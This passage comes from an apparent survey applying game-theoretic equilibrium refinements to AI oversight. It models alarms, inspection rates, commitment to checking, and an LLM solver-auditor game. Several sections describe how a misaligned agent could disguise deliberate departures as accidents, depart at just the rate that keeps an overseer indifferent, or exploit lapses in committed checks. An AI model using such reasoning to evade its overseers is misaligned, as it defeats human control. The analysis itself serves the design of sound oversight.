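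In their first example, player 1 can end the game or pass the move to player 2, who chooses U or D. Player 2 prefers U, and player 1 would pass the move if it expected U. In another equilibrium, player 1 ends the game because player 2 threatens D, but the threat is empty. They then add a second version of the game, which occurs with tiny probability and in which player 2 is better off with D. Only player 1 knows which version is being played. Player 1 ends the game in the ordinary version and passes the move in the rare one. Player 2 therefore moves only in the rare version, where D is the right choice, so the threat is no longer empty, however rare that version is.

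Fudenberg and colleagues proved that, with doubts this broad, every Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise passes their test. That includes equilibria in which the overseer plans to ignore every alarm from a well-meaning agent. The plan makes sense if the overseer takes an alarm to mean that the agent knows of a reason why carrying on is better for the overseer. Sometimes an agent does, as the warehouse robot in Tong's game knows about the broken shelf bracket. But this interpretation is dangerous when the agent may be misaligned, because the overseer would treat each departure from expected behaviour as evidence that the departure was justified.

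The overseer has less to doubt if each player knows its own payoffs and has no private information about anyone else's. An unexpected move by the agent can then reveal something about the agent's aims but nothing about the overseer's interests. Some equilibria that are not subgame perfect still survive, because the other players may infer that someone who has deviated once will probably deviate again. They could make a similar inference after a slip in a player's whole plan, but here the player deviates on purpose.

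Fudenberg and colleagues also let players' private information be correlated, for example because the players may have gone to the same school or had similar game theory teachers. A developer and its agent are much more closely linked, since the developer trained the agent. If the same carelessness could leave a tool misconfigured and an agent badly trained, finding the misconfiguration would be some evidence against the agent, which it wouldn't be if the two errors were independent.

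In *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, Reny (1992) turned his objection to persistent rationality into a weaker requirement, that a player's strategy be optimal only at information sets the strategy itself does not rule out. In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé shows that this requirement leads to the same outcomes as his own model, which includes a small chance of behavioural types that follow a fixed plan whatever their payoffs.

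Dilmé illustrates this with a game of Reny's. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives both 1, or continue. If player 2 continues, player 1 chooses between 0 for both and 3 for both. If player 2 takes player 1's first "continue" to be a slip by a rational player, player 2 expects player 1 to choose 3 for both and so continues. Knowing this, player 1 should continue on purpose.

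Now suppose that ordinary players in player 1's position stop, but one player in 100 is a type that continues and then chooses 0, and one in 10,000 continues and then chooses 3. If player 2 sees "continue", it puts the chance of getting 3 at about 1%, so it stops and takes 1. An ordinary player 1 is therefore right to stop and take 2.

Dilmé proves that the two interpretations, slips at single steps and behavioural types, allow the same outcomes if each player moves at most once along any path. Each player moves only once in the alarm game, so the overseer needs to know only how likely the agent is to be at fault, and can ignore whether a departure would be an accident or part of a plan.

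Whether the agent made a mistake or is misaligned matters once it acts again. Suppose an investigation confirms that the agent caused the alarm, and the overseer must decide whether to release it again. Well-meaning agents depart by mistake once in 10,000 releases, and one agent in 100,000 is misaligned and always departs. Before the alarm, the chance of a departure was about 0.01%. After a confirmed departure, the chance that the agent is misaligned is 0.00001/0.00011, or about 9%, so the chance that it departs next time is also about 9%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the agent is misaligned, even though misaligned agents are ten times rarer than accidental departures.

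Dilmé also finds that the same equilibria survive if all players are rational but slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. So when we predict which outcomes are possible, it matters little whether the overseer suspects a malfunction or a conflicting goal.

### Who could have gained from it?

Forward induction, usually traced to Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 paper *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, treats an unexpected move as deliberate. The observer asks what a rational player could have hoped to gain by the move and uses that to predict the rest of the player's plan. If an agent gives up a safe payoff of 2 to reach a position where one action yields at most 1 and another could yield 3, the overseer should prepare for the second action.

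By this reasoning, the overseer should suspect the agent when the alarm goes off. Suppose the agent has the same payoffs as before: −4 if it departs and is halted, 1 if it departs and is left running, and 0 if it complies. The developer gains nothing from a misconfiguration, whatever the overseer does. Only the agent could have hoped to gain by causing the alarm, so the overseer should halt the agent, even if its slips are much rarer than the developer's.

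That conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that someone caused the alarm on purpose. With the fixed rates above and a well-meaning agent, ten alarms in 11 come from a misconfiguration, and an overseer that always blamed the agent would halt a blameless agent in those ten cases. Developers can also gain by deviating, for instance by skipping a configuration step to save time, and then forward induction no longer singles out the agent.

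A misconfiguration usually fits the slip model well, since nobody wants it and one such mistake reveals little about the developer's aims. Suspected misalignment concerns the agent's aims, so the model needs an agent type with different payoffs alongside well-meaning agents that slip by accident. But somebody has to choose the prior probability of misalignment, and the 9% above came directly from that choice.

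### Departures that look like slips

An agent with other aims has a reason to make its departures look like accidents. The calculations below use the same invented payoffs for the agent. If the overseer trusts the 9% figure, which assumes a well-meaning agent, it repairs the configuration after every alarm, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 each time it departs.

An overseer that knows it faces a strategic agent will not always repair. In equilibrium, the agent departs just often enough to bring *p* to 1/3, or one departure for every two innocent alarms. The overseer halts the agent after about one alarm in five, which makes the agent indifferent between departing and complying.

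If the developer misconfigures the tool ten times in 10,000 releases and there are no false alarms, the agent departs about five times, once by accident and four times deliberately. With the false alarms, there are about 110 innocent alarms and the agent departs about 55 times. Removing the false alarms would cut departures by a factor of 11, but making the agent less accident-prone would not cut them at all, as in the release game.

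The agent may also be able to choose what its departures look like. Suppose the overseer investigates every alarm and can recognise an ordinary departure, but cannot tell a disguised one from a misconfiguration. A strategic agent would disguise all its deliberate departures, and the investigation would catch only its accidental ones. A record of configuration changes that the agent cannot alter would help, because the overseer could rule out a developer's mistake when the record shows no faulty change.

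## Are costly slips rarer, and should a player plan for its own?

What an overseer should believe after an alarm depends on which slip is more likely, and sequential equilibrium does not specify this. A natural guess is that people make a mistake less often when it would harm them more, because they take more care when more is at stake. The economist Roger Myerson formalized this guess in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978).

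### Proper equilibrium

For a small number ε, a set of strategies is ε-proper if every player gives every action some positive probability and, whenever one action has a lower expected payoff than another, plays the worse action at most ε times as often as the better one. If ε is 0.01 and a player has three actions of different value, the middle one is at most 1% as likely as the best, and the worst is at most 1% as likely as the middle one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. Every game has at least one proper equilibrium. Every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but Myerson gave an example of a perfect equilibrium that is not proper.

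A variant of matching pennies illustrates the difference. Player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up. Player 2 can either grab the penny or guess which side is up and win it if the guess is right. Grabbing always wins the penny, so player 2 grabs in every Nash equilibrium, and it makes no difference how player 1 hides it. Even "always heads" is part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, because the modeller may assume that player 2, on the rare occasions when it guesses by mistake, guesses heads and tails equally often.

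Properness rules out that assumption. If player 1 usually hides the coin heads up, guessing tails is a worse mistake than guessing heads, so player 2 almost never guesses tails. Player 1 would then do better to hide the coin tails up. In the only proper equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads half the time, which prepares it for a guess that it doesn't expect.

Myerson also objected that an option nobody would want can change which equilibria are perfect. Dán (2025) reproduces his example, shown below, in *Computational Game Theory*. Both players always receive the same payoff.

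| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| B | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Without B and R, M and C together form a Nash equilibrium, but not a perfect one, because any small chance of L makes T better than M. Adding B and R, which could represent wiping the records that both players rely on, makes M and C a perfect equilibrium, even though B is never better than M and is usually worse, and the same is true of R compared with C. If player 2 slips to R more than half as often as to L, player 1 is better off with M, which loses 7 against R, while T loses 9.

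This reasoning fails under properness, because R is a far worse mistake for player 2 than L and so must be far rarer. Only T and L remain, which is also the prediction in the smaller game.

### Properness and the alarm

Properness compares the actions of a single player, so it doesn't determine whether the overseer should suspect the developer or the agent. If each would lose something by its own mistake, misconfigurations must be rare compared with correct configurations, and departures must be rare compared with compliance, but the ratio of misconfigurations to departures can be anything. The equilibrium in which the overseer halts the agent at every alarm is proper, and so is the one in which it always repairs the configuration.

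Properness helps when one player could have set off the alarm in two ways. Suppose the agent either skipped a log entry, at a loss of 1, or sent a file to the wrong address, at a loss of 2. In the limit, the overseer should be certain that the agent skipped the entry. The overseer should be just as certain if the losses were 1 and 1.01, but it is hard to believe that any real agent's errors depend so sharply on such a small difference.

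The ranking also uses the losses of the player who slips. By this definition, a mistake that would be a disaster for the overseer but causes the developer no loss is no rarer than any other choice that seems harmless to the developer.

### Control costs

Myerson's definition assumes that costly slips are rarer but doesn't explain why. Van Damme supplied a reason with a model of control costs, in which a player can reduce its mistakes only by making an effort. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2000) presents a version in which each player chooses both an intended strategy and its own probability of a mistake, ε. The player's payoff is what it earns in the game minus δ*v*(ε), where *v* measures the effort of holding mistakes down to ε and δ measures how much effort matters compared with the game. Eliminating mistakes would take infinite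 effort, so the player reduces ε only until a further reduction would take more effort than the avoided loss is worth.

With one of their effort functions, *v*(ε) = ε − ln ε, a player that would lose *l* from a mistake chooses ε = δ/(δ + *l*). If δ is 0.001, a player that stands to lose 1 errs about once in 1,000 decisions, and one that stands to lose 1,000 errs about once in a million. If effort becomes less burdensome and δ shrinks, both rates fall, but their ratio stays close to 1,000.

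So slips with larger losses are rarer here, but only in proportion to the loss. Van Damme and Weibull show that under mild conditions all mistake probabilities go to zero at the same rate, whereas properness requires the worse mistake to become infinitely rarer than the milder one. Van Damme's earlier model gave the same result. For an overseer weighing two explanations of an alarm, the ratio of losses is a more defensible starting point than certainty that the milder mistake occurred.

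Control costs have another consequence, which is less welcome. Return to the release game with free checks and a well-meaning agent that departs by mistake at rate *e*. An overseer that forgets to check loses 1,000*e* on average, so its care depends on how careful the agent is. With the same formula and δ = 0.001:

| Agent's slip rate | Average loss from a forgotten check | Share of checks the overseer forgets | Unchecked departures |
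|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 50% | 1 in 2 million |

The agent has become 1,000 times more careful, but the overseer is only twice as safe because it has stopped paying attention. Similarly, in a small game from Van Damme and Weibull, one player has a move that is worse only if the other player slips, and keeps making it a sizeable share of the time even as avoiding mistakes becomes almost effortless. The resulting equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect, because that would require the player never to make the move.

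### One more manual step

So far each player has had to think about other players' slips. Answers differ on whether it should also plan for its own.

Suppose a developer can finish now for a payoff of 10 or take one more manual step, such as copying a configuration by hand. The step also yields 10 if the developer does it right, but −990 if they botch it. If they botch it with probability *b*, the step yields 10 − 1,000*b* on average. That is less than 10 for any *b* above zero, so extensive-form perfection selects finishing now.

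Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which van Damme introduced in 1984, allows both choices. At each information set, the player chooses a best plan from there on, taking into account that other players may slip, now or later. It assumes that it will carry out its own plan without error, even if it has just made a mistake. The example has no other players, so both choices are worth exactly 10.

Whether properness requires a player to plan for its own slips depends on what the player ranks. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* works through a game with the same structure. Under extensive-form properness, the player ranks single actions while its own later behaviour stays fixed, slips included. The extra step is then a mistake, and finishing now is the only proper choice. If the player instead ranks complete plans, it has four: finish now while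 intending to do the step right if it ever came to that, finish now while intending to botch it, take the step and do it right, or take the step and botch it. The first three are each worth 10, and only the fourth, which ends in −990, has to be rare, so the player can give almost all the probability to taking the step and doing it right.

The disagreement exists only because the two choices are tied. If the step paid 11 when done right, taking it would be optimal under all of these concepts, because they let the chance of a slip go to zero. A developer with a fixed error rate would still do better to finish now if it botches more than about one such step in 1,000. At one botched step in 200, which seems quite possible for manual work, taking the step would lower its average payoff by about 4.

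### Mertens's objection

The case against planning for your own slips comes from Jean-François Mertens (1995), who showed that it can lead players to weakly dominated (inadmissible) choices. In his example, two players vote secretly on which of them should do a task. The task is worth 1 to both if done correctly and 0 if not. If both vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for itself, one is chosen at random and doesn't learn that the choice was random. If each votes for the other, an outsider who never makes mistakes does the task.

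A player that can rely on itself should vote for itself, because doing so is never worse and is better whenever the other player might get the job and botch it. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, both players vote for themselves. But in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium, at least one player considers itself at least as likely to botch the task as the other, and votes for the other. Mertens noted that Harsanyi and Selten had wrongly written that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies. In a passage that Blume and Meier quote, he called quasi-perfection "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

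Others have followed him. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (2021), Farina and Sandholm report a consensus that quasi-perfection is the better refinement, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) uses it as the axiom that captures backward induction.

The objection seems weaker for oversight. Suppose the two voters are a developer that botches one configuration in 100 and an overseer that botches one in 1,000. The developer is right to vote for the overseer. Its vote looks inadmissible only if we assume that a player always carries out its own plan perfectly, and slips were added to the model to drop that assumption. Mertens's example does show that extensive-form perfection makes the players agree about who is more likely to slip, and a developer and an overseer may well disagree about that.

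Blume and Meier find the quasi-perfect choice in a game like the manual-step one odd, because the player risks a later mistake when it could secure its best payoff at once. In their compromise, perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player allows for its own future slips but treats them as infinitely less likely than those of the other players. Formally, the probability of the player's own slips goes to zero first, and the probability of the others' slips goes to zero afterwards. In the manual-step example there are no other players, so the developer's own tiny chance of a slip breaks the tie and it finishes now. In the game where a player can keep the move or hand it to its opponent, the opponent's slips outweigh its own, so the player keeps the move.

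Blume and Meier prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with perfect recall and that it avoids dominated choices both in complete plans and in single moves. They know of no other concept that does. It isn't always extensive-form perfect, and no concept could refine both perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium, because in some games the two sets don't overlap. But for almost all payoffs the quasi-perfect equilibria are also the same as the perfect and sequential ones, so the dispute is only about ties. Blume and Meier say they don't mean to change applied practice.

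Their assumption about slips would also be a poor one for a developer investigating an alarm. They suggest extending it to groups whose members trust one another more than outsiders, but a developer that treated its own team's slips as infinitely rarer than the agent's would blame the agent for every alarm. With the fixed slip rates used earlier for the alarm, it would be wrong in 10 out of 11 cases.

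### When only one side slips

In many AI applications, one player is a program that carries out its strategy exactly and the other is a person or a weaker system. Farina and Sandholm's one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is meant for this case. The imperfect player gives every action some small probability, and the machine player plays a best reply to that strategy. The equilibrium is the limit of these strategies as the imperfect player's slip probabilities go to zero.

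One-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium suits oversight only if the overseer is the player that never errs. In the alarm game, the alarm rings if and only if the agent departs. If the overseer is an automated monitor that never errs and the agent sometimes slips, the monitor halts the agent at every alarm, as in the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. If instead the agent never slips and the overseer is a fallible person, the alarm never rings, so nothing tests the overseer's plan, and the plan to ignore four alarms in five survives in equilibrium.

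Farina and Sandholm warn of this in games that aren't zero-sum, where one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. In their example, one player can stop, which gives it 0 and its opponent 2, or continue, after which the opponent chooses between 1 for both and −1 for both. If the first player never continues by mistake, the opponent can threaten to choose −1 for both without ever having to do it.

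An overseer could make its game zero-sum by assuming the worst case, that the agent gains whatever the overseer loses. In the release game, it would then check every release, instead of the one in five it checked against an agent with the original payoffs. This policy is safe but uses five times as many checks.

### Which refinements can a computer find?

The release game is small enough to solve by hand. A model with several tests, tools and logs can have thousands of information sets, so it matters whether an algorithm can find the refined equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game tree. For two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, researchers have found such algorithms for all the concepts below. The list comes from *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum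 Games*, whose own result is in the last row.

| Refinement | How it treats slips | Year of algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form perfect | Players slip when choosing a complete plan | 2006 |
| Sequential | Slips only generate beliefs | 2006 |
| Normal-form proper | Worse plans are much rarer | 2008 |
| Quasi-perfect | Players ignore their own future slips | 2010 |
| Extensive-form perfect | Players slip at single information sets, and plan for it | 2017 |
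| One-sided quasi-perfect | Only the imperfect player slips | 2021 |
| Quasi-proper | Worse actions are much rarer, and players ignore their own future slips | 2021 |
| Observable perfect | Only slips that everyone can observe matter | 2023 |
| Extensive-form proper | Worse single actions are much rarer, and players plan for their own slips | 2026 |

The 2026 algorithm gives each player's actions the weights 1, ε, ε² and so on, scaled to add up to 1, with the largest weight on the best action. For three ranked actions and ε = 0.01, the probabilities are about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. The algorithm then finds a formula for the equilibrium that holds for every sufficiently small ε, so it can take the limit exactly as ε goes to zero. It takes the limit of ratios, such as the chance of an alarm followed by a halt divided by the chance of an alarm. Both chances go to zero, so dividing their separate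 limits would give 0/0 and leave the overseer's plan undefined. Sam Ganzfried, who wrote the paper, credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the proof. He does not yet have an efficient implementation.

### How one algorithm works, and how well

Farina and Sandholm did run their algorithm. They write the machine's problem as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with the slip size ε as a parameter. A standard solver finds a best solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, and the variables that define this corner are called a basis. The algorithm sets ε to one in a million, solves the program, and checks whether the same basis stays best as ε goes to zero. If so, the basis gives the exact limit. If not, the algorithm makes ε 1,000 times smaller and tries again.

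In the one-sided version, ε affects only the quantity to be maximised, not the constraints, so each round can start from the previous round's corner. In the two-sided concepts, ε also changes the constraints, which makes the calculation slower and numerically fragile.

When slips are added to the program, the minimum probability for a sequence of *k* actions by one player should be ε to the power *k*. Farina and Sandholm found a small game in which setting the minimum at ε for every sequence leads, in the limit, to a player choosing at random between a good move and a strictly worse one.

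The method was tested on three sizes of Leduc poker (a simplified card game), the card game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and the last betting round of a real hand from the match in which the program Libratus beat top professionals at Texas hold'em. These are the times needed to compute player 1's strategy in four of the games.

| Game | Possible endings | One-sided quasi-perfect | Quasi-perfect | Extensive-form perfect |
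|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 13,824 | 5.5 s | 26 s | 56 s |
| Leduc poker (largest) | 98,956 | 8.4 s | 43 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Liar's Dice | 147,420 | 27 s | 2 min 18 s | 11 min 2 s |
| Hold'em endgame | 21.6 million | 19 min 36 s | failed | failed |

Computing refined strategies was still ten to 100 times slower than computing ordinary Nash strategies with commercial software. To test whether the refined strategies played better, Farina and Sandholm ran both kinds against imperfect opponents taken from successive stages of a program learning through self-play. The refined strategies usually earned more, but the ordinary ones did better in some cases, such as parts of Liar's Dice. A Nash strategy may happen to handle an opponent's mistakes well, since its definition doesn't rule that out. Farina and Sandholm call the comparison a smoke test and say it doesn't establish an advantage against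 human opponents. Half-trained poker programs are also very different from engineers who misconfigure a monitor, so the experiments are better evidence of how fast refined strategies can be computed than of how much they help.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Oversight games are rarely zero-sum. A check that finds nothing lowers the overseer's payoff without raising the agent's, and some accidents hurt both players. Even an ordinary Nash equilibrium is harder to find in these games than in zero-sum ones. With two players the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any in a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. With more players it belongs to a harder class, FIXP.

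Refinement usually adds little to this difficulty, according to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026). *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) places quasi-proper equilibrium in the same complexity classes as Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) does the same for normal-form proper equilibrium in game trees, a problem open since 2008. It also gives the first natural exception, showing that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in polytope games, a broader class in which linear inequalities describe each player's strategies.

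Anagnostides and colleagues show that checking whether a given set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium is also NP-hard with three players, even when all three have identical payoffs. Solving the game numerically with a tiny slip rate isn't reliable either. In some three-player games, the result stays far from every perfect equilibrium unless the slip rate is doubly exponentially small, on the order of 1/2^(2^*n*), where *n* grows with the size of the game. These are worst cases, and a game between a developer, an agent and an overseer with a few choices each is easy to handle. But the results are a reason to be wary of large simulations with slips set to "almost zero".

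The games here are potential games, in which a single function rises by exactly as much as a player gains whenever that player alone changes its action. Games where everyone has the same payoff are the simplest kind, and Overman and Bayati study conditions under which their Oversight Game has a potential. Such games always have an equilibrium without randomisation. Players can reach one by taking turns to switch to their best action, because every switch raises the potential and it can't rise forever. Anagnostides and colleagues find that a perfect equilibrium without randomisation is in general as hard to compute as an ordinary one. They give fast methods for certain congestion games, where players share resources that get worse with use. In some games, taking turns leads quickly to a Nash equilibrium but needs exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is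 true.

Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, give a numerical method for finding normal-form perfect equilibria in games with any number of players. The method starts from an easily solved artificial game and gradually deforms it into the real one, following the equilibrium along the way.

### Announcing the plan first

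An overseer may be able to publish its checking policy and stick to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In such a game, a refinement should make the leader's commitment sensible even in parts of the game that the follower reaches only by mistake. Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2019) extend quasi-perfection to this case in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* and give an algorithm that finds approximate solutions in games with thousands of nodes. They knew of only one earlier study of such refinements when they wrote their 2018 preprint, so there is much less to draw on than for games without commitment.

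In the release game, if the overseer commits to checking slightly more than one release in five, the agent does best to comply. The overseer then loses about 0.2 per release, compared with 1 without commitment. If the agent still slips at rate *e*, the loss rises to about 0.2 + 800*e*, or 0.52 when the agent slips four times in 10,000 releases. Under commitment, making the agent more careful reduces departures, because the agent no longer has a reason to make up for fewer accidents with deliberate departures.

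The overseer's own slips become more dangerous, however. Suppose it commits to checking 20.1% of releases and forgets one planned check in 100. It then checks only 19.9%, just below the 20% needed to deter the agent. An agent that knows this departs every time, and the overseer loses about 800 per release. If the overseer instead planned to check 25% of releases, it would lose an extra 0.05 per release, but the agent would stay compliant even if the overseer forgot almost a fifth of its planned checks.

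## What if errors are too common to be treated as vanishing?

An overseer that forgets one planned check in 100 errs too often for a theory in which errors become infinitely rare. Such theories break ties and determine how to respond to alarms that never go off, but they don't predict how often people or AI systems will choose badly. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) modelled errors that occur at realistic rates and depend on the payoffs.

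### Errors that become rarer as they lose more

In their model, each player estimates the average payoff of every action, with a random error in each estimate, and takes the action that looks best. The other players can't see these errors, but they know how large the errors tend to be, and therefore how often the player will choose each action. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that confirms itself: if every player expects the others to choose with these probabilities, its own error-prone choices also follow them. ("Quantal" is a statistical term for a choice among separate options.)

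Most applications use the logit version, which assumes that the errors are independent and all follow one particular distribution. The probability of choosing action *a* is then

exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the average payoff of *a*, the sum runs over all the player's actions, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes ever closer to always taking the best one. With two actions whose payoffs differ by *g*, the player takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ*g*)).

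| Payoff lost by the error | Error rate at precision 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.09% |
| 14 | 0.00008% |

The error rate depends only on the product of precision and payoff gap, so a precision of 7 with a gap of 1 also gives 0.09%. A precision value therefore can't be interpreted until the modeller has fixed the units of the payoffs.

In Selten's model, the rate of slips does not depend on the loss they cause. In van Damme and Weibull's model of control costs, doubling the loss roughly halves the error rate. In the logit model, doubling the loss from 7 to 14 makes the error about 1,100 times rarer, so small changes in the assumptions have large effects. In the release game, a check is worthwhile only if the agent departs more than once in 1,000 releases. Under the logit model with precision 1, a well-meaning agent that would lose 7 by departing does so slightly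 less often than that, and the overseer should never check. If the agent would lose 6, it departs in 0.25% of releases, and the overseer should always check.

The logit formula suits errors of judgement better than errors of attention. Someone who is asleep when the alarm sounds will miss it whether the agent is about to delete one file or a whole database. But at precision 1, the logit formula implies that an overseer that would lose 999 by not halting the agent almost never makes that mistake. A fixed slip rate describes lapses of attention better, and a model can include both kinds of error.

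Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) explain in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the random errors can represent mistakes, but also things that the player cares about and the modeller left out. An agent that looks noisy may be responding precisely to a reward that its developer doesn't know about. The formula is the same in both cases, but more careful execution would reduce only the mistakes.

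As the errors go to zero, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games, the modeller can select a single Nash equilibrium by starting from equal probabilities at λ = 0 and following the solution as λ rises.

### Errors at every stage of a game

McKelvey and Palfrey defined an agent quantal response equilibrium for sequential games in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). They applied quantal response to Selten's agent normal form, so each player errs independently at each information set and takes later errors into account, including its own.

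Because every action has some positive probability, Bayes' rule gives the overseer a belief even after an alarm. That belief determines whether the overseer should blame the developer or the agent, which sequential equilibrium left open. Suppose that, whatever the overseer does, a misconfiguration lowers the developer's payoff by 5 and a departure lowers a well-meaning agent's payoff by 7. At precision 1, the developer errs in 0.67% of cases and the agent in 0.09%, so the agent is at fault after about 12% of alarms. That is below the earlier threshold of one third, so the overseer should repair the configuration. If the two losses were reversed, the agent would be at fault after 88% of alarms, and the overseer should halt it.

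The answer depends on comparing the developer's and the agent's losses on one scale and knowing how precisely each chooses. Sequential equilibrium needs much weaker assumptions.

How the modeller draws the tree also affects the error rate. Suppose the agent can comply, leak a file by email or leak it by upload, and either leak would lower its payoff by 4. At precision 1, it leaks 3.5% of the time if it chooses among all three at once, but 1.8% of the time if it first chooses whether to leak and then how. A modeller who lists ten ways to break a protocol and one way to follow it in a single choice therefore makes departures more likely. Many game theorists hold that two trees with the same strategies and payoffs should have the same solution, a requirement called invariance, and the 1998 paper notes that its equilibrium violates this systematically.

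### The release game as an inspection game

The release game is a type of inspection game, the economists' term for a game in which one player may break a rule and another decides whether to pay for a check. When players never err, raising the agent's loss from 4 to 9 halves the rate of checking but leaves departures unchanged, as calculated earlier. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989 and again in 1990, in *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

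Logit errors change the result. The agent departs less often as the overseer checks more, and the overseer checks more often as the agent departs more, so exactly one pair of rates satisfies both formulas. A higher penalty makes the agent depart less at any given rate of checking, and the overseer responds by checking less. This can't bring departures back to their old rate, because the overseer checks less only when departures are rarer. Both rates therefore fall.

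The following rates come from the release game's invented payoffs, with the same precision for both players.

| Precision | Agent's loss if checked | Departures | Checks | Unchecked departures per million releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.20% | 72% | 540 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.093% | 34% | 620 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.084% | 17% | 700 |
| no errors | 4 | 0.1% | 20% | 800 |
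| no errors | 9 | 0.1% | 10% | 900 |

The higher penalty makes departures about nine times rarer at precision 1 but reduces them by only a tenth at precision 10. In all three pairs, however, it increases the number of unchecked departures, which are the only ones that harm the overseer. To benefit from a higher penalty, an overseer has to keep its checking rate from falling, for example by committing to the rate in advance.

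Noise also pushes the overseer towards checking half the time, which is more often than it would check without errors. This is the wrong direction for a busy overseer, since people who stop paying attention generally skip checks.

### What players do in the laboratory

Agarwal and colleagues summarise laboratory experiments on inspection games by Heiko Rauhut, and by Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen. Inspectors inspected less when the punishment was higher, as the equilibrium without errors predicts. But offenders responded to the penalty more than they would in that equilibrium. Both findings are in the direction that logit errors produce, though any model in which offenders dislike larger penalties would fit them as well.

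In 2008, Selten and Thorsten Chmura published more detailed evidence on a wider class of games. They ran 12 games in which two players each choose between two actions and, as in the release game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The experiment had 108 groups of eight people, who played for 200 rounds. In each group, four people always played one role and four the other, and the experimenters matched them at random.

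*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) fitted several models to these results. It measured misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies equal the observed ones and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the 12 games, the misfit was 0.0847 for Nash equilibrium and 0.0093 for the logit version of quantal response, about nine times smaller. The improvement varied widely between games. In one, the misfit fell from 0.43 to 0.02, while in another the misfit for Nash equilibrium was already at most 0.003, so the logit model could improve on it only slightly.

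The comparison somewhat favours the logit model, because Zhao and colleagues could choose its precision separately for each game after seeing the results, whereas Nash equilibrium has no parameter to adjust. Still, the improvement is large for a single adjustable parameter.

### A solver and an auditor that learn

Trained AI systems are a different kind of player, because they change their behaviour gradually as they receive rewards. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues study, a solver gives an honest answer or a misleading one, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for judgement. Misleading brings the solver an extra gain Ω. The solver receives *r*<sub>A</sub> if nobody audits it or the verdict is good, and the lower amount *r*<sub>M</sub> if the verdict is bad. The auditor earns a reward for a catch, pays for each audit, and pays a further penalty for a false alarm. In the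 only equilibrium of the basic game,

- the share of honest answers is (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty);
- the share of answers audited is Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

The solver's penalty affects only how often the auditor audits, and the auditor's payoffs affect only how often the solver is honest. With the release game's numbers, an extra false-alarm penalty of 9 would raise the share of misleading answers from 0.1% to about 1%, because misleading answers would have to be more common for auditing to be worthwhile. Doubling the catch reward would halve the share. Agarwal and colleagues caution that rewarding inspectors can have perverse effects, as the economist Luciano Andreozzi showed in his 2004 paper *Rewarding policemen increases crime*.

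Errors by the judge can also lead the auditor to audit everything. In the extended version of the game, the auditor is rewarded whenever the judge rules an answer bad, even if the ruling is mistaken. Suppose the catch reward is 1,000, an audit costs 1, there is no false-alarm penalty, and the judge wrongly condemns one honest answer in ten. Auditing an honest answer is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 1 = 99 to the auditor, so it audits everything. With the same payoffs, it would do so if the judge wrongly condemned more than one honest answer in 1,000.

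Agarwal and colleagues tested the approach on programming tasks, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for writing code. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor then writes a single test meant to expose a bug, or declines. They scored each outcome by how much the people in charge would like it, giving 1 for a correct program left alone, 0.5 for a wrong one that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that nobody catches.

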